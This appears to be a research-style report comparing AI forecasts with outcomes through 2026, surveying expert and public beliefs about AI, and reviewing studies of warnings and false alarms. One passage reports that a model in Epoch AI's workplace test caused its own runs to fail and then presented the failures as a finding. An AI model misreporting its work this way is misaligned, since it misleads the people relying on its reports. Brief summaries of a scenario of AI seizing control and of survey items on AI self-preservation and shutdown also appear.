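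Cotra also listed tasks that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026. One was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. In May, a mathematician who co-wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* said that if a person had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation. Another task was matching top players at the video game Slay the Spire 2. That forecast still held in October, when the best model won 35% of its games at the hardest setting and top players won about 95%.

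### Two stories about the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has twice written forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, which he and several colleagues published in 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development until superhuman systems can take control from people. Critics compared it to science fiction.

In early 2026 the group that wrote the scenario estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in their story. By October, Todd put the figure at 70% to 90%, using an updated estimate from the same group. At 65% of the predicted speed, an event set 24 months into the story would take about 37 months to arrive, and at 80% it would take 30. Revenue grew faster than in the story, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

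A review on the blog Second Thoughts examined the most important part of the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research. The reviewer first reported that this speedup was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. The authors replied that he had misread the number. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and from that lower starting point its help had grown about as fast as they expected. The reviewer corrected the post. Nobody can observe the speedup directly, though, and one of the authors calls their figure an educated guess.

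The story's first two years are also the less controversial part. A reader of the review complained that the story describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge jump, and that being right about the ordinary progress doesn't make the jump likely. The story's accuracy so far does make it more worthy of attention than one that had already failed. But people who expect the jump and people who don't would have predicted much the same for 2025 and 2026.

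Kokotajlo published his earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen the excitement about chatbots in 2023, the American restrictions on chip sales to China, and the shift from making models bigger to having them work longer before answering. He underestimated how many people would regularly talk with chatbots by 2026, predicting hundreds of millions. He also expected no effect on economic growth.

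His main error was about a social harm. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet where liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but he isn't certain because the people who run bot farms or measure their effects don't publish what they know. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and his prediction that there would be no self-driving cars was too cautious.

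A story like this is hard to score because it contains dozens of details without probabilities, and a friendly reader can count a near miss as a success. Predicting the agents correctly five years ahead was still impressive. The propaganda forecast shows that someone can predict AI's capabilities and still be wrong about how people will use them.

### Who keeps the score

Many of the people who score these forecasts have a stake in the result. The people who wrote *AI 2027* also estimated how well its forecasts are doing. Epoch AI wrote its review of the 2025 survey with the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and with Kokotajlo's organization. Todd had publicly argued that advanced AI might arrive soon, so his conclusion partly supports his earlier view, although he is frank about what he got wrong.

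AI companies also supply some of the results. The 82% on Cybench came from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. OpenAI assigns its own risk ratings and dropped its category for persuasion before anyone could score that forecast. A rating can rise because a model has become more dangerous or because the company has become more cautious.

Companies can also train for a benchmark. If they do this for the benchmarks that forecasters use, the forecasts will look too low even when AI's broader abilities have grown only as fast as people expected. Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, but that was the one benchmark in its comparison where the median forecast was too high, because several respondents had expected this work to raise the score more than it did.

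Question wording can also distort results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed that one headline result came from a question about what panelists would say rather than how likely the event was.

These problems affect the size of the forecast errors more than their direction, because revenue comes from customers and the mathematical proofs are valid whether or not anyone scores the forecasts.

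### Where forecasts ran ahead of events

Company leaders are the main group that expected too much. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they were predicting human-level AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029. 2026 is almost over, but it is too soon to judge most of these predictions. If Todd's rule of thumb also held for longer forecasts, something promised within two years would take two to six years.

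In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives him four points out of ten, because the agents appeared but most companies were still struggling to use AI beyond trials. The word "may" makes his claim hard to refute, but an investor or a minister would probably have taken it as a prediction.

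Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, Todd reports. They slightly underestimated AI use, predicting that it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%.

Revenue forecasts are harder to classify. The AI Digest respondents expected revenue to reach $16 billion, but they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI calculates that starting from the right figure and assuming revenue would triple would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. Todd may have overestimated revenue for 2026 by predicting $225 billion for the leading companies. High revenue shows that customers want AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes them more productive.

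The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some had thought job losses and safety fears would make the public much more concerned.

### High scores and unfinished work

One reason AI has affected the economy less than its scores suggest is that it still can't do many ordinary jobs well enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from the work of their employer, Epoch AI, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own Google account and one attempt at each task. The researchers graded the output by the standards they apply to staff.

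The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics. Both did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

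A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of six newer models. None met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index.

This is a small test at an unusual employer, and one attempt without human help is a harsh condition, since most people who use AI at work check its output and ask for changes. AI is also improving on tests of this kind. Import AI (2026) reported a significant increase in July in scores on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. But the results fit a pattern that Hong and colleagues describe, in which benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas it can't check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running.

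A model that only partly succeeds at a task can also be closer to being useful than it looks. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model will produce an acceptable report about 1% of the time. At 82% it will succeed about 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Epoch AI has already seen this happen with basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Its staff now partly automate that work. A government that waits for large effects on employment before preparing may therefore get much less warning than the slow start suggests.

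## What experts, AI company staff and the public believe

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but expected very different things by 2030.

| Belief or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
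| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online between August 11 and 23, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees between August 9 and 12, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study. Morning Consult drew its respondents from a volunteer panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic did not weight its employees' answers, and it says they are not an official company forecast.

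Both groups saw a list of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and estimated when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. They were to judge what was technically possible, regardless of whether any company would use AI that way.

Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know," depending on the question, and the reported percentages exclude them. If 20% had no opinion about the Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected one would be 31% of everyone asked. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. These differences make the public look more decided than it is, but they can't explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

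The answers about people's own work are harder to interpret. A programmer at an AI company and a nurse could agree completely about AI and still give different answers, because much of the nurse's work is physical. The Nobel question doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the groups disagree about AI itself.

AI company staff may expect more progress because they see more of the technology in use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. But people who already expect fast progress are probably more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and employees with shares gain if investors come to agree with them. Nobody can check either group's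 forecasts until 2030. Outside forecasters have recently underestimated progress, which is a reason to take the staff seriously, though company leaders have tended to predict things too early.

The public's expectations can also change quickly. Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between September 17 and 24, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%. OpenAI had announced its Navier-Stokes solution on September 8, which might explain the rise, but the survey doesn't show why people changed their minds.

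Anthropic also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied growth of 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. The respondents didn't predict these growth rates themselves, and another model might produce quite different ones. Still, 5.4% is roughly double the usual rate, so the public is hardly dismissing AI.

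Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The researchers conclude that the groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labor market. If so, people who came to share the staff's view of AI would also come to share their view of unemployment. But the link could also arise because generally pessimistic people expect both outcomes, without believing that one leads to the other.

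### Why experts disagree

Experts outside the companies give much later dates for a harder milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. That assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes the possibility that AI reaches the milestone after this century or never does.

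These dates are consistent with what Anthropic's staff expect, since an AI system could make a brilliant discovery in chemistry and still be a poor editor. But an official who hears only that insiders expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could plan very differently from one who hears only that experts expect AI to match professionals around 2050, even though both reports are accurate.

Experts are also more positive about AI than the public is. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and separately surveyed and interviewed AI experts. The report describes the two groups as far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. People can evidently be enthusiastic about AI without opposing regulation.

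*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked with it for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

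Beliefs about capability differed too. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
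| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The most worried group therefore also had the most confidence in current methods. But only seven safety researchers seem to have answered these questions, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh.

Less worried experts also knew less about some ideas from safety research. One is scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, but accounted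 for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also makes the experts sound less informed than they were. The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed the experts' answers, but this is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because one short passage covers little of the research.

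Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a fellowship program that also funded it. This makes it risky to generalize from the finding that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The links between beliefs are somewhat safer to generalize, but self-selection can distort those too. If skeptics replied only when they had strong views, the two clusters would look more distinct than they are.

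### What the public fears and wants

Job loss is the most common fear about AI in the United States, according to a YouGov survey for Anthropic (2026) conducted in November and December 2025. Of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue." Most of these fears are about AI that works fairly well.

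"Worried" here includes everyone who was at least "somewhat worried," which covers four of the five points on the scale. The same survey found that 75% of people thought AI was as good as humans or better at research, and 44% thought so for service and support. "As good as humans or better" includes the middle of the scale.

Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Seventy-one percent supported government involvement in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. That result is hard to interpret because the wording would also let someone who wants the government to pay for faster development say yes. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, a majority supported more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy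 (56%) and child safety (52%).

More recent polls show considerable alarm. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Later that month the AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties.

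People can think AI is moving too fast without making slowing it down their top priority. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 27% chose slowing development for safety, compared with 47% who chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% who chose putting safety ahead of growth. Opinion may have changed in the ten months between the polls, but the question format also matters. People can call any number of things a high priority, but they have to leave some out when they can choose only three.

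### Does believing in AI's power lead people to want stricter rules?

The budget model assumed that people might spend more on safety the more powerful they think AI is. Surveys give only indirect evidence about this, because they measure fear and trust much more than beliefs about AI's capabilities.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed the answers of 1,099 US adults surveyed between May and July 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They then used a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts support when the others stay the same, and adjusted for age, politics, income, exposure to AI and several other characteristics.

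| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk is more worried than about 84% of people, if answers follow a bell curve. This person's predicted support for slowing AI is about half a standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar person with average worries. Personal characteristics alone explained 6% to 8% of the differences in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

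Perceived risk differs from perceived capability, though. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The model therefore can't distinguish people who fear AI because they think it is capable from those who fear the harm it could do by failing.

Believing that AI is more capable could also increase trust in it, which would partly cancel the effect of greater fear. Suppose that a one standard deviation rise in capability belief raised perceived risk and trust in both AI and its makers by 0.3 each. If the numbers in the table were causal effects, support for slowing AI would change by

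0.3 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.18 = +0.05,

which is very little. If perceived risk rose by only 0.2 and both kinds of trust by 0.4, support would fall by 0.03. The 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are invented, but they show that even a strong link between fear and regulation doesn't tell us what a change in capability beliefs would do.

Before any adjustment, people who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust companies and AI, which goes with opposing a slowdown. The positive numbers for trust in government in the table come from comparing people who trust companies and AI equally. They also come from a broader index that includes whether people think governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting governments.

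Wording may also have affected the answers. On average, people rated their agreement at 4.90 out of 7 for supporting a regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing one. If their answers had been perfectly consistent, the second figure would have been 3.10. The difference is small, but it suggests some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The questions about risk and bans also asked people to agree with statements, so this habit could make the link between them look stronger than it is. A general dislike of AI could do the same by making people see danger everywhere and favor any restriction.

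In a German telephone survey in June 2023, 1,506 people were asked about one AI capability, whether AI will produce content that nobody can tell apart from human work. They were also asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to build a network of which beliefs depend on which others. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate.

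Part of that finding is close to circular, because someone who says the planned law isn't strict enough has already said there should be a law. The researchers also decided some of the network's directions in advance, such as allowing politics to influence beliefs about AI but not the reverse. That assumption is usually sensible, but it means the network can't show whether worry about AI changes how people vote.

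About 6% of the people in Anthropic's large survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less about every harm listed and were much less likely to want AI slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them supported government involvement, compared with 71% of all respondents. People familiar with AI may therefore be more opposed to a slowdown but no less supportive of other rules. But these users were more often young, male and college-educated, and many had always liked new technology. Daily users also don't necessarily believe AI is powerful, since regular use can teach people about its limits.

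Among Field's experts, beliefs about control were closely tied to how fast they wanted AI to advance. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the claim that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8. Beliefs about control may therefore help explain why people who expect very powerful AI disagree about what to do.

Anthropic's comparison of staff and the public found a large difference in beliefs about AI capability. It doesn't show whether staff would support stricter rules than the public, because it only covered what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. A better test would ask the same people about capability, control and benefits several times over a few years, and check whether their views on policy changed after their views on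 capability did.

Such a survey would also have to make people choose between uses of money. If someone calls both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control extremely important, we still don't know whether she would split a budget of 100 units evenly between them, or whether she would pay higher taxes to raise the budget to 140.

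## How people react to warnings and false alarms

Experiments can show whether warnings change what people believe about AI, because researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Surveys record those beliefs but can't show whether warnings caused them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method to test the distraction claim on individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. About 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

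Some participants read five headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity, each with the opening lines of a story. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. Not every experiment included every question. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

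| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | February | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
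| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted the P values upward because three or four of that many tests would pass by luck alone.

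The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably draw concern away from immediate harms, and in February they even raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms.

The best evidence that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms is the May result, in which people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. June's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of up to 0.2 points is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

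Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The qualifier is sensible because participants read only a few headlines and answered right away, and years of coverage could have a different effect.

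The rating scales are a bigger limitation because they let people call every risk serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding and regulation.

The experiments also grouped risks by whether they were immediate or existential, not by whether they came from AI's failures or its abilities. Job losses counted as immediate, but they mostly happen because AI works well enough to replace people. Hoes and Gilardi therefore didn't test whether hearing about very powerful AI makes people forget that the software their benefits office uses might be faulty.

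### When people have to choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen warnings and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

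Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people each one would move. Saying that a message would make you sign a petition is also easier than signing one. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the most popular theme might therefore worry people a lot but lead very few of them to write to Congress.

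The researchers want to build public pressure for AI regulation and advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of such a disaster. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The ranking also predates the events of 2026, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which may have changed how people respond to such warnings.

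Together, the two studies suggest that an extinction warning can persuade people that AI is more dangerous without giving them much reason to act. If so, such warnings are unlikely to displace public concern about present harms, but they may also do little to prepare governments for catastrophic ones.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to general safeguards, such as independent audits and testing before release, that also help prevent catastrophes. They warn that the pressure could instead lead to shallow measures, like age limits for chatbots.

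Some experimental evidence suggests that warning people about a fairly narrow, present harm from AI can increase support for much broader restrictions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of stopping AI development and use altogether. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported this. A total ban is a crude response to fake campaign videos, so the readers may have been expressing disapproval more than choosing a policy.

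### How much one text or talk can change

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI. One version described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and another made the same points in mechanical terms. When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favored little or no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This result doesn't support the claim, common among critics of AI hype, that human-like wording inflates beliefs about AI, though years of reading such wording could still have an effect that one session doesn't.

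Another 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society changed was very strong. The drop in confidence is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the difference. It was unclear whether the excerpts made people more afraid of losing control of AI, and with so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect.

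A live event can change more minds, at least among people who choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. A moderator, Greg Kestin, then put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 audience members before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

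Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two of them lowered theirs. This fits Field's finding that reading about AI risk did little to change experts' answers. But there was no comparison group at Harvard, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

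Greater concern doesn't necessarily change people's views on policy. According to *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, news items made Americans and Dutch people more aware of extinction risk from AI but no more likely to endorse military involvement in AI development.

All of these texts warned about AI, praised it or explained it. There seems to be no published experiment in which people read that AI is overhyped and then say how worried they are or what governments should do. This is a serious gap because both sides make confident claims about the effects of such messages. Critics of hype think debunking would direct attention to faulty products, while critics of underclaiming think it would make people complacent about powerful systems. A good test would give one group an accurate account of AI's limits and another an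 outdated one, then ask both to divide a fixed budget between checking existing products and preparing for misuse.

### A game about icy roads

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a warning after an earlier one proved false. Weather researchers have studied this for decades, because forecasters issue many warnings and people soon find out whether each one was right.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the cry-wolf effect in a computer game with 388 students. Most of them played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter days, the player saw a temperature forecast and a computer program's advice about whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted before a freeze cost $5,000. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance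 of a freeze was at least 20%. Players who did well won a few real dollars.

The researchers varied how readily the program advised salting. The last column shows what a player would have spent by always following its advice.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | False alarm rate | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
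| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

In a controlled experiment on weather decisions, players whose program gave 38 false alarms trusted it less, followed its advice less often and made worse decisions than those whose program gave 29. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers called this cry-wolf effect moderate and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant one in weather decisions.

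The players had some reason to follow warnings less often. The most cautious program gave 11 more warnings than the best one, and nine of those were false. The chance of a freeze on those days was too low to justify the cost of salting. But the players also became less willing to follow the good warnings, which was a mistake.

Making the program slightly less cautious than the best policy didn't significantly improve compliance or decisions. This is a poor way to win trust, partly because of the tradeoff shown in the table. Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% would lower the false alarm rate only from 64% to 53%, and the program would miss 11 of the 18 freezes instead of two.

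Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice worked better, improving both compliance and decisions. A warning that gives a 25% chance of freezing doesn't look wrong when the night turns out mild, and it lets players decide how much risk to accept.

But in an earlier version of the game, in which the best policy was to salt at 17% or above, players who saw only the probability often left the roads unsalted when it was between 17% and 23%. Players who saw only the advice followed it for about three days on average before they began ignoring it. Players did best when they saw both, because the probability made the advice credible and the advice made clear that even a fairly low probability was worth acting on.

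The stakes in the game were tiny, and most of the players were about 19 years old. Freezes also happened about as often as the forecast probabilities implied.

### Tornado warnings

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people in places where false alarms are more common.

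In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

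This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size. Forecasters therefore couldn't save lives simply by warning less often, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes, or by warning more often, which would do the reverse.

The study measures deaths and injuries, not whether people took shelter. Places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also have weaker houses or make approaching tornadoes hard to see. A regression can adjust for such differences only if someone has measured them.

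For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in counties affected by 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month of the event, and interviewed 804 people about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But once the researchers took other factors into account, a county's actual ratio didn't predict how common people there thought false alarms were. The simple correlation between the two was 0.075, so the actual ratio explained less than 1% of the variation in people's impressions.

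Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no sign of the usual cry-wolf effect. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People's impressions of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, as were those who thought the alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

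### Why the findings conflict

The studies measured different things. Someone who hesitates for five minutes before going to the basement can truthfully tell an interviewer that she took shelter, even though the delay could have killed her. Surveys also miss the people who died. Casualty figures can therefore show an effect that surveys can't, though weak houses or storms at night can also raise casualties.

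Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in 17 counties, but everyone in a county shared the same false alarm ratio. Their comparison therefore uses at most 17 different ratios, so a few unusual counties could change the result. Only about 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Lim and colleagues surveyed far more people, but all in one region, where false alarm ratios may vary less than across the country.

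The game probably differs most from real life in what people learn afterward. The players found out each morning whether the road had frozen. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, but it doesn't announce this to the public. Real residents don't seem to keep count of false alarms at all, unlike the villagers in the Bayesian model of lost credibility, who counted them perfectly.

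People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% defined it as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% defined it as a warning given without good reason. Some in the second group said forecasters had lied to them. That group also tended to think false alarms were more common, while the first group tended to think they were rarer. The correlations were small, about 0.15 in each direction, and they don't show which belief came first.

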